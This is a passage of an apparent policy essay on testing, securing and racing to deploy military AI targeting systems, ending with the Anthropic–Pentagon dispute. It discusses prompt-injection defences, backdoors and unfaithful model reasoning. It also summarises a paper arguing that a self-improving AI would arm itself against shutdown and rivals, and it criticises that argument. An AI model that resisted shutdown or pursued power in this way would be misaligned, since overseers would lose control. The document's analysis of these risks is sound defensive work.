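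Before software can run on a US military network, it also needs an authorisation to operate, in which an official accepts the security risk of connecting it. Kane and Chaudhry point out that this decision is separate from judging whether the software does its job. A model can be secure enough for the network but too inaccurate for a targeting cell.

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy directs the department's chief AI office to arrange deliveries so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. According to Courtney, authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. Kane and Chaudhry give 12 to 18 months for some authorisations and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no department decision-maker reported a wait under six months. If a supplier releases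 a new model every three months and authorisation takes six, the model will be two versions old when staff first use it.

Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day rule to the June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, but the memorandum contains no such deadline. It calls for "rapid onboarding" of new models and requires rigorous testing. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. Some of these methods may never become public, because the memorandum allows classified versions.

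The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as listing "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks. Some delay is probably waste, such as when one service repeats another's security review of identical software. The FY2026 defence act requires a faster process for reviewing software for authorisation, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. But if the board waives a test, the department doesn't get the information that the test would have produced.

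Courtney proposes matching review time to risk. Office tools such as chatbots and document summarisers would get an automated 72-hour check. Intelligence aids that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review by the next service, and targeting software would go through a full assurance case. This is sensible, but it depends on software being used only within its category, and an office chatbot's summary can end up in a target file.

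### What the 2026 defence act requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, could help fill the gap in testing. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide security policy that covers prompt injection, model tampering and attacks through suppliers. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the department buys, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team to write a common method for assessing models.

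| Section | Requirement | Deadline | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Security policy | Mid-June 2026 | Unclear |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practice | 31 August 2026 | Unclear |
| 1513 | Security framework for procurement | Not a single fielding date | Unclear |
| 1533 | Assessment team | 1 June 2026 | Not established by mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
| 1533 | Common assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
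| 1533 | Assessment of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

Even if the department meets the last deadline, the first full assessments may come nearly two years after Maven's use in Iran. By then its suppliers will probably have replaced the models several times. Section 1533 also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. Maven would easily qualify, but a specialised program that ranks targets for a cell of 20 people would not, however many strikes it influenced.

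### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. Sources disagree on the size of the cut. Kane and Chaudhry say it was roughly half the staff, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts it at nearly 100 civilian posts. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites 173 weapon programmes on the test office's 2025 oversight list, or nearly four for each of the 46 staff.

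Hegseth said the office performed redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) finds that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track buying route. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of that route.

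The department's responsible-AI office is even smaller. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI across the department at that time. Individual services do much of the work themselves, so the office's three staff don't have to check all 378, but they can't give much help with a new model every month.

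Outsiders will also find it harder to see test results because the Pentagon ended its public reports on weapons testing in August (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for commercial frontier models already in military use, though its guidance for contractors would be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The House Armed Services Committee has proposed both a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models faster.

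### Technical defences and their measured results

Better software could reduce the burden on testers. From about 2020 to 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called GARD to defend models against adversarial inputs. It produced open tools that let developers attack their own models and compare defences, but these tools don't make a detector safe in the field.

In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported civilian research on a leading defence for models that classify small photographs, which is to train them on adversarial images. Their model classified about 94% of ordinary images correctly, but only about 74% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3% of its brightness range. It would still misclassify about one attacked image in four, and the attacker could choose which image to use.

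DARPA's newer programme, SABER, aims to build a standing red team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems with poisoned data, physical patterns and electronic warfare. Measured results from such attacks would be closer to what commanders need to know, but none are public.

Filters that check text for hidden instructions have done badly against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A filter can still stop a careless attacker, but testing it only against old attacks will overstate its protection.

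Limiting what a compromised model can do works better. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL, a design in which the model that reads untrusted text can't choose the agent's actions. It completed 77% of a set of office tasks with guaranteed protection against certain attacks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That is a modest reduction in completed tasks for a design that keeps the agent from following instructions in a captured document, though the document can still make the summary false. NGC2's automatic quarantine applies the same principle of isolation to whole applications.

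Using several different models helps only if they fail differently. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software for the same missile-defence problem and ran each version a million times. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues reported a similar problem with language models in 2025. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An officer who treated their agreement as confirmation would often be misled. Different models may be more useful against adversarial patterns, since in the decal simulations a pattern designed for one model had much less effect on another.

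A provenance record can show how far an attack has spread, though it can't detect one. Courtney proposes an "AI bill of materials" that would list each model's data, its training history, any components from other developers and the results of attacks on it. If a company later discovered a backdoor in one component, the Army could look up every system that used it. The record would also help enforce section 1532 of the act, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, bans AI from DeepSeek and from countries including China and Russia. The record would be of little use if a supplier didn't know what its own training data contained.

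### Monitoring after fielding

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to support timely detection of data drift, meaning a change in the inputs after fielding. It also requires support for automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Software can detect some drift by comparing new images with the training data, for example when today's images are much darker. But the software won't detect that a record is out of date.

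People have to check results against the truth to detect a rise in errors, and this takes time. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets a day, its error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and a team thoroughly re-examines 50 nominations daily. Over ten days, the team would expect to find 20 errors instead of 10. The total would rarely exceed 16 at the old rate, so the increase would probably be clear by then. But the system would already have produced about 200 more wrong nominations than at the 2% rate.

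Wartime monitoring is harder still because nobody may be able to visit the site after a strike. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem and the supplier still offers the old model. The White House memorandum requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would protect against a surprise update but not against a fault present from the start.

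### Working without the software

If no version of the system is trustworthy, staff have to work without it. Browne and Bailey say a military AI programme should have, among other things, a fallback or "kill switch" before deployment. A switch is easy to build, but its value depends on what people can do after they use it.

If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 without it, a cell that nominates 1,000 targets a day with Maven would nominate about 10 without it. The commander could keep more trained analysts in reserve, which is expensive, or decide beforehand which 10 targets matter most. The slower pace may be acceptable in a planned campaign against buildings, but it would be much more dangerous for a ship under missile attack, which needs a simpler automatic defence as its fallback.

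Skills also disappear without practice. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because satellite navigation might fail or come under attack. A satellite receiver gives a position accurate to within metres almost immediately. A star sighting takes minutes and is accurate to a mile or two, but that is still good enough to keep a ship off the rocks. A targeting staff could similarly build some target files by hand each month from the original images and reports, even though the software could save them hours.

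Someone on duty also needs the authority to disconnect the system. If the decision has to go to a general, a corrupted list may remain in use for hours. If any shift officer can decide, working systems will be stopped by mistake more often, and an enemy may try to trigger false alarms. A compromise would let the shift officer suspend new recommendations immediately but require a senior officer to confirm a longer shutdown within an hour. Staff could keep using the maps and messages in the meantime, unless those were also suspect.

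### The IAPS recommendations

The policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways offers four recommendations for making decision-support systems safer. Its proposal to pay for more testing now has the strongest support, because the section 1533 framework isn't due until June 2027, the existing manual excludes language models, and the people who would fill the gap are scarce. The memo also proposes realistic "military ranges" for testing systems under time pressure and in crises that might escalate.

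The memo also recommends extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. It calls for a named person accountable for each engagement, a legal review of the software, and careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. The legal review would close an obvious gap, but reviewing every target would take a large staff. If each of three stages took 30 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 nominations a day would require about 125 people on 12-hour shifts. The main benefit of this requirement would probably be to force commanders to nominate fewer targets.

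The memo also calls for purchasing standards that require systems to resist manipulation and produce faithful, readable records of their reasoning. Logs of what a system read and did are worth keeping, but its written reasoning is weaker evidence. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time. That model is now old, but a buyer would need evidence that a newer model's explanations were faithful before relying on them. Even if an explanation is faithful, the reasoning it describes may be based on a false record.

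The remaining recommendation is to train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise how these systems fail. The West Point experiment gives some reason for optimism, because cadets relied more on an adviser when they knew it was well tested. But officers can't make that adjustment if nobody has tested the current model. The memo names de-skilling as a danger but doesn't ask staff to practise with the software switched off. Regular practice without it would maintain their skills and show commanders how many targets their staff could handle if they had to disconnect the system.

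## Whether to deploy before the system is secure

A government may have reasons to use a decision-support system that it knows is insecure. If it waits, a less careful rival might field a similar system first and gain an advantage in a war or crisis. But deploying the system adds to the risk of a disaster, such as a war started by a false warning, that would hurt both countries and probably their neighbours. The rival's leaders can reason the same way, so both sides may end up using systems that neither considers ready.

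In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a mathematical model of this dilemma that covers any risky technology states race to deploy. One of their examples is an AI adviser that misreads intelligence and recommends a pre-emptive strike. They labelled the paper preliminary, and no journal version seems to exist. The Centre for the Governance of AI mentions none in its listing of the paper, and economists were still citing the 2022 manuscript in September 2026.

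### Knowledge levels, deployment and payoffs

Two states compete to be the first to use a technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round, the states see each other's level and then choose at the same time. A state can wait or choose full deployment, which means using the most capable version its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can also choose partial deployment, which means using a weaker version that it understands better. After each round, every state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology, so the race ends without a disaster.

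Below level 3, an attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or turn out to be a dud. Full deployment is more likely than partial deployment to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. If both states deploy, the more capable version takes effect first, with a coin toss to break ties. The other version matters only if the first is a dud.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad it is to lose to this particular rival. At e = 0.3, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, so a state certain to lose would accept up to a 30% risk of disaster in exchange for otherwise certain victory. Because e is below 1, the model excludes leaders who would prefer a disaster to defeat.

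### When a safer system raises the risk

In the paper's low-enmity example (e = 0.3), one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Partial deployment has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues vary the risk of full deployment and look for equilibria, meaning sets of choices where neither state would gain by changing only its own choice. Where there are several, they take the one with the least overall risk.

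| Disaster risk of full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully |
| About 17% to 20% | Deploys partially | Waits | Deploy fully |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Deploy partially |

With the paper's other values, a 22% risk from full deployment gives the race about a 4% chance of ending in disaster. If engineers cut that risk to 16%, the chance of disaster rises to about 17%, because both states now deploy at once. This is risk compensation, which means taking greater risks because a technology has become safer. A much larger cut, to the 5% minimum the example allows, would bring the chance of disaster back down to about 5%.

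When states are more hostile to each other, they deploy fully even at greater risk, so making the technology safer is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large, or work on making a weaker version of the technology safe so that states choose it instead.

This advice fits systems that are not yet in use better than it fits Maven, which the United States already uses for most of the targeting chain. Withholding a fix from Maven would leave a working system exposed. Risk compensation is more plausible when a fix opens up a new use. For example, an army that had kept an AI agent away from its target database might connect the two after a supplier halved the success rate of prompt injection. The sharp thresholds also depend on leaders knowing the risk precisely, and few governments could tell 16% from 22%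 with the test evidence they have.

### Capable laggards

In the model, a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one. In another of the paper's examples, a state at level 1 faces an 11% risk of disaster if it deploys its best version. At level 2, it can deploy an equally capable version at a 1% risk. A laggard that expects to lose before it catches up may therefore gamble on the 11% version. The leader may then hurry too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

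The laggard deploys before its system is secure only if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of working. Otherwise it waits, and the race becomes riskier when it catches up. A laggard whose technology has almost no chance of working is often the safest rival. US limits on chip exports to China could therefore raise or lower the shared risk, depending on how far behind they leave China. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to manage the technology gap and prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model.

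*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such races. In the experiment, 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

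The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. The opponent's previous choice mattered more. In one analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80%. The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in one main version of the analysis but not in another. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment didn't test a shared disaster. It still gives a reason to doubt that actors adjust to changes in danger as closely as risk compensation requires, and to expect them to copy a reckless rival.

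### One round between tied rivals

Suppose two rivals are tied at level 2 and enmity is 0.3. Full deployment has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 5% chance of being a dud, which leaves a 75% chance of winning. This example leaves out partial deployment and later rounds to keep the calculation short.

If the rival deploys fully and the state abstains, the state's expected payoff is

0.20 × (−1) + 0.75 × (−0.3) ≈ −0.43

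If both deploy, the second system matters only in the 5% of cases where the first is a dud. The total risk of disaster is therefore

0.20 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.21

One of the two wins about 79% of the time, so each loses about 39% of the time, and the payoff from matching the rival is

−0.21 + 0.39 × (−0.3) ≈ −0.33

| The state's choice | Rival deploys | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | −0.33 | −0.20 |
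| Abstain | −0.43 | 0 |

A state that cares about the risk of disaster can thus still have a good reason to deploy and add to that risk. If the rival is going to deploy anyway, abstaining lowers the total risk by only one percentage point and gives up any chance of winning. But if the rival abstains, the state does better by abstaining too. The payoff of zero for mutual abstention is too high, since somebody will win a later round. If both waited until one of them had mastered the technology, each would have an even chance of losing, for an expected payoff of −0.15, which is still better than the −0.20 from deploying alone.

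So in this round, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes the same pattern among competing firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. The pattern disappears when the risk is low. If full deployment had only a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a state would do better by deploying than by waiting and facing a 50% chance of losing later, even if its rival held back.

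The rule about who goes first carries much of this result. It assumes that once one state wins, the other's system can no longer cause a disaster. Suppose instead that both systems operate at once and can fail independently. The total risk is then

1 − 0.80² = 0.36

and matching the rival yields about −0.46, slightly worse than abstaining. Stafford and colleagues expect that relaxing their rule would leave their main results intact, because a win would still prevent disasters in later rounds. In this single round, however, it reverses the choice. With independent disasters, matching is better only if e is above about 0.37. Under the original rule, it is better whenever e is above about 0.03.

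Two targeting systems in a long war look more like the independent case. Each side's software keeps running even if the other side's fails, and either could misread a bunker or a radar track. Here, abstaining from deployment would reduce the shared risk by much more than one point.

### Whether there is a decisive prize

The model also assumes that the first success settles the competition. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a related model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory by more.

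In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the hurry comes from the prize. In an illustrative model, three AI companies racing each other finish the last stage of development in 18 months, whereas under a common rule they would take 69. Part of the difference comes from the contest for the market, and part from each company bearing only some of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe. Removing it after the companies have been made to bear the full danger closes less, and the average over both orders is 65%. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the average falls to 44%. The numbers can't be applied to armies because the model is about companies, but they suggest that beliefs about the prize have a large effect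 on how fast rivals go.

Decision-support systems have not produced a decisive advantage so far. Maven supported almost all of the US strikes on Iran, but the war continued after Central Command had reportedly gone through most of its targets. Delta has helped Ukrainian forces find and hit Russian units but has not ended the invasion. These cases don't rule out a decisive advantage from much stronger AI, but a government can't assume one when it decides whether to field a target-ranking program this year.

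A lead may also be short. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the view that states must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, he argues, it makes no sense to trade lasting safety for a temporary lead. But the figures come from general tests, and an army's advantage also depends on its data, training and weapons. Even a lead of a few months could matter if war broke out in that time. Still, Abiri's point weakens the case for rushing in peacetime, when nobody knows whether a war will start before the lead disappears.

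When a race has no final prize, rivals can also respond to each other, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster. When that risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. When it is high, it is an equilibrium for both to pace themselves but not for both to race. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

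One fairly clear case of a state holding back is the US decision to give up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the development programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own. The Soviet programme didn't win the Cold War, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States could hold back because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state with no such substitute would find it harder to give up a technology that its rival kept.

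### Whether insecure AI gives an advantage

A system that the enemy can fool or break into may be worth much less than its test results suggest. In the round above, suppose the state's own system is a dud half the time because the enemy has learned how to mislead it, while its disaster risk stays at 20% and the rival's system is unchanged. Under the original rule about who goes first, the payoff from matching the rival falls from −0.33 to about −0.42. This is practically the same as the payoff from abstaining, so the state would be adding to the risk of disaster for almost no benefit.

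Khlaaf and Myers West argue that US officials and companies use the race with China to justify weaker safety and security standards, and that the resulting systems give China more ways to attack. In their view, trying to stay ahead could therefore put the United States at the disadvantage it wants to avoid. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

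They also doubt that military AI has shown much benefit. That is too strong for 2026. Maven reportedly lets a small staff do the work of a very large one, and Ukraine relies on Delta in daily combat. But producing more targets helps only if the targets are real. A faster system would also reveal more to an intruder who could read its target list, as might have happened with the early NGC2 prototype, because the list would have more entries.

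The size of the advantage therefore depends on the opponent. An armed group without hackers may be unable to exploit an insecure system, so the system's ordinary accuracy matters most. Against China or Russia, a government should expect some of the benefit to disappear once the enemy has studied the software. Success against a weaker opponent is poor evidence of how the software would perform against a major power.

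### Whether safety and performance conflict

Stafford and colleagues assume that a more capable version of a system is also more dangerous. They give the Cold War example of President Eisenhower, who allowed US commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications wouldn't stop them. This made the weapons faster to use but harder to control safely, and he knew it raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command".

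In targeting software, safety and effectiveness often go together. A missile that hits a school because of an outdated record kills civilians and does nothing to the enemy. Correcting the record makes the next strike safer and more effective. Access limits and activity logs take some engineering time, but they keep a single stolen tablet from exposing a division's plans.

Other safeguards do reduce performance. Reviewing each target for 30 minutes leaves time for fewer targets, and requiring independent evidence may give a mobile launcher time to escape. The CaMeL design protects an agent from certain planted instructions but makes it somewhat less able to finish its tasks. A government that treats safety and performance as one trade-off will probably reject safeguards that barely affect performance along with those that reduce it substantially.

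Abiri also disputes the belief that rules slow innovation. He cites a US pilot programme in which 67% of participants said a risk-management framework had streamlined their processes, and a study in which financial start-ups raised 15% more money after joining a supervised testing scheme. These cases show that a well-designed process can save time, which is a reason to fix slow reviews before waiving them. But both are civilian cases with voluntary participants, so they aren't evidence that a six-month security review speeds up a military programme.

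### The US argument for speed

The Department of War takes the opposite view in the strategy that Secretary Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. The strategy describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, in which "speed wins". Officials are to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" and to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

The strategy's best argument is that armies learn by using AI. It calls for giving AI to operators, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Soldiers do find faults that testers miss, and Delta's developers have used their feedback to improve it. An army that has never used such software will also be bad at using it when a war begins. A Ukrainian commander under attack can't wait a year for an assurance case, because drones do damage every night that he waits. In the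 model, enmity is close to 1 for a country fighting for its survival.

The strategy applies the same reasoning to all seven of its main projects, which range from office chatbots to agents that assist with strikes, but the balance of risks can't be the same for all of them. A strike on a false target can kill a family before any feedback arrives, while a bad draft of a memo wastes an hour. Learning from use also requires someone to find out which recommendations were wrong. The public text requires measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not of error rates, though the classified annexes may require more.

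The claim that moving slowly is the greater risk might be correct, but the strategy includes no estimate of either risk. To support the claim, the department would need to show how much a delay of, say, six months would reduce its chances against a particular opponent, and how often the untested system would fail in the meantime. The comparison might justify deploying missile defence quickly but delaying a system that predicts an enemy's intentions. Under a general instruction to move faster, the department has no reason to make that comparison.

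### Risk thresholds and the Cold War precedent

Khlaaf and Myers West object to who makes these judgements as well as to the result. They cite Chauncey Starr, the engineer who proposed numerical limits for nuclear risk. Starr had worked on the atomic bomb and supported its use against Japan, and he developed his methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union. If the United States could set safety limits in those conditions, they argue, competition with China is no excuse for abandoning them. Starr also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

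Safety Integrity Levels, an engineering scale for how often a safety function may fail when someone needs it, show what a threshold looks like. The lowest level allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest allows it in 0.001% to 0.01%. If the scale applied to a targeting program that got 2% of its nominations wrong, the program would fall in the lowest level. The comparison is loose because human reviewers catch some of the errors, but it shows how far ordinary AI accuracy is from what engineers expect of critical equipment.

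The nuclear precedent supports the claim that a country can keep its standards while racing, but it is less helpful for deciding how much risk to accept in war. Starr's limit was for power stations, whose neighbours gain little from a slightly faster start. People under bombardment might reasonably accept a riskier air-defence system than they would in peacetime. Elected governments could set different limits for different uses and publish at least the broad ones. Commanders would still have much less freedom than if they were told to treat every risk as if the country were at war.

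### Just preparation for war

In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan approach the question through just war theory, which traditionally covers when a state may fight and how. A newer branch, *jus ante bellum*, asks how a state should prepare so that it is less likely to start an unjust war or fight unjustly. Davidovic and Regan accept that states may develop military AI, including decision-support systems, to protect people, but they set two conditions. A state must test a system rigorously before deploying it, including how the system divides work between people and machines. The state must also avoid developing AI in ways that frighten other states into deploying theirs without such tests.

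The second condition addresses a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations make another feel threatened and arm in response. AI makes this worse because its capabilities are in the software. Two drones with identical hardware may have very different abilities, and an inspector can't see the difference without access to code that the owner wants to keep secret. The software also changes quickly, so even an accurate estimate is soon outdated. States may therefore assume the worst about each other's capabilities.

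The race models support this concern. In the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* version of their article, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and so raise the risk. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. But more information doesn't always help, because a laggard could learn that it is close enough to gamble.

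Davidovic and Regan recommend confidence-building measures between states and careful language about preparing for war. The January strategy does the opposite when it speaks of "dominance" and an "AI arms race". A Chinese planner would learn more from US deployments than from slogans, but would also learn from the strategy that US officials may field systems before they fully trust them, which is a reason to fear American accidents as well as American strength.

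The report allows for gradual deployment, although the first condition seems to require waiting. A state facing an urgent threat might be unable to meet that condition in full. In "shadow testing", a system makes recommendations in real conditions, but nobody can act on them. Staff compare its choices with their own and with what later turns out to be true. Commanders then let it handle low-risk tasks before more dangerous ones, much as a hospital gradually gives a junior doctor more responsibility.

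This resembles partial deployment in the race model. It weakens part of the strategy's case for speed, because soldiers still gain experience and developers still get feedback. It takes staff time, because people must keep doing the work the software is meant to take over. It also gives up some immediate advantage, so a government would have to resist pressure to switch on the full version as soon as early results looked good.

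### How protective aims can lead to militarisation

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a future AI that can improve itself and has goals affecting the whole world would face pressure to arm, even if it wanted only to help people. It would need to protect them from rival AIs and from governments trying to shut it down. That would require power, so it would put off helping people until it had enough. It might never reach that point, because it could always imagine another rival.

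Turchin and Denkenberger cite two human precedents in which, they suggest, the means of defending an idea did more harm than its founders expected. Christians presented their faith as a religion of love, but Christian empires fought wars against outsiders and one another. Soviet communists promised workers better lives, but they spent a large share of the country's resources on the Cold War and helped create the risk of nuclear war.

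The argument is about an AI that plans to take over, which today's decision-support systems don't do. It applies to the people who build and buy these systems only by analogy, and its historical examples are selective. Many movements with ambitious aims never formed an army, and some states have given up weapons they already had. Unlike the AI in the argument, governments also have voters, courts and allies who can object.

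The analogy still helps us recognise a pattern of reasoning. A company might decide that the world is safer if a careful developer leads, that leading requires military contracts, and that keeping the contracts requires fast releases. Even if each step is sensible, the company could end up supplying a system it wouldn't have approved at the start. It could guard against this by writing down, before the first contract, which test results or uses would make it stop.

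## Choices for those who want to protect people but depend on the system

Anthropic banned two uses of its Claude models in its military terms, and in 2026 the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic presents itself as a socially oriented actor, meaning a state, company, organisation or commander whose aims include the safety of people beyond its own side, even if that means losing some advantage. A company with such aims can supply a model with or without limits, or refuse to supply it. Commanders, governments and aid organisations often have less freedom to refuse.

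### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains the fullest public account of the terms of use. Military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with those limits in place, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

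That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. A promise to obey the law resolves neither concern, because a use can be lawful even if the model is bad at it. The department replied that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. That is also a serious argument, because voters can't remove a company's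 board the way they can remove a president.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, where he also wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies. On 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, though the military could keep using Claude for up to six months.

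Neither limit covered software that recommends targets for a person to approve, so neither would have prevented an error like the one in Minab, even if the department had accepted both.

### The supplier's power to interfere

In a four-page memo arguing for the designation, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, leaving the department dependent on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record link this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

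Anthropic replied that it could not interfere. It gave evidence that it can't see the department's prompts or access, change or shut down a deployed model, and the government did not rebut this evidence in California. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic couldn't enforce its two limits technically, because they existed only in the contract. Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the operation.

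In December 2025 Anthropic said it might allow exceptions to the limits, but Michael described this offer as a demand that officers call the company in real time for permission. Exceptions make a safeguard more flexible, but an officer who has to call a company before acting could reasonably feel that the company had joined the chain of command.

Anthropic's limits were open and the department had accepted them, so they were not a case of capture. But if software refuses a task during an operation, the officer using it has the same immediate problem whether an intruder or a published policy caused the refusal.

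### Two courts and two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws with different definitions of supply-chain risk, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
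| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | No violation, since the cause was a refused contract term |

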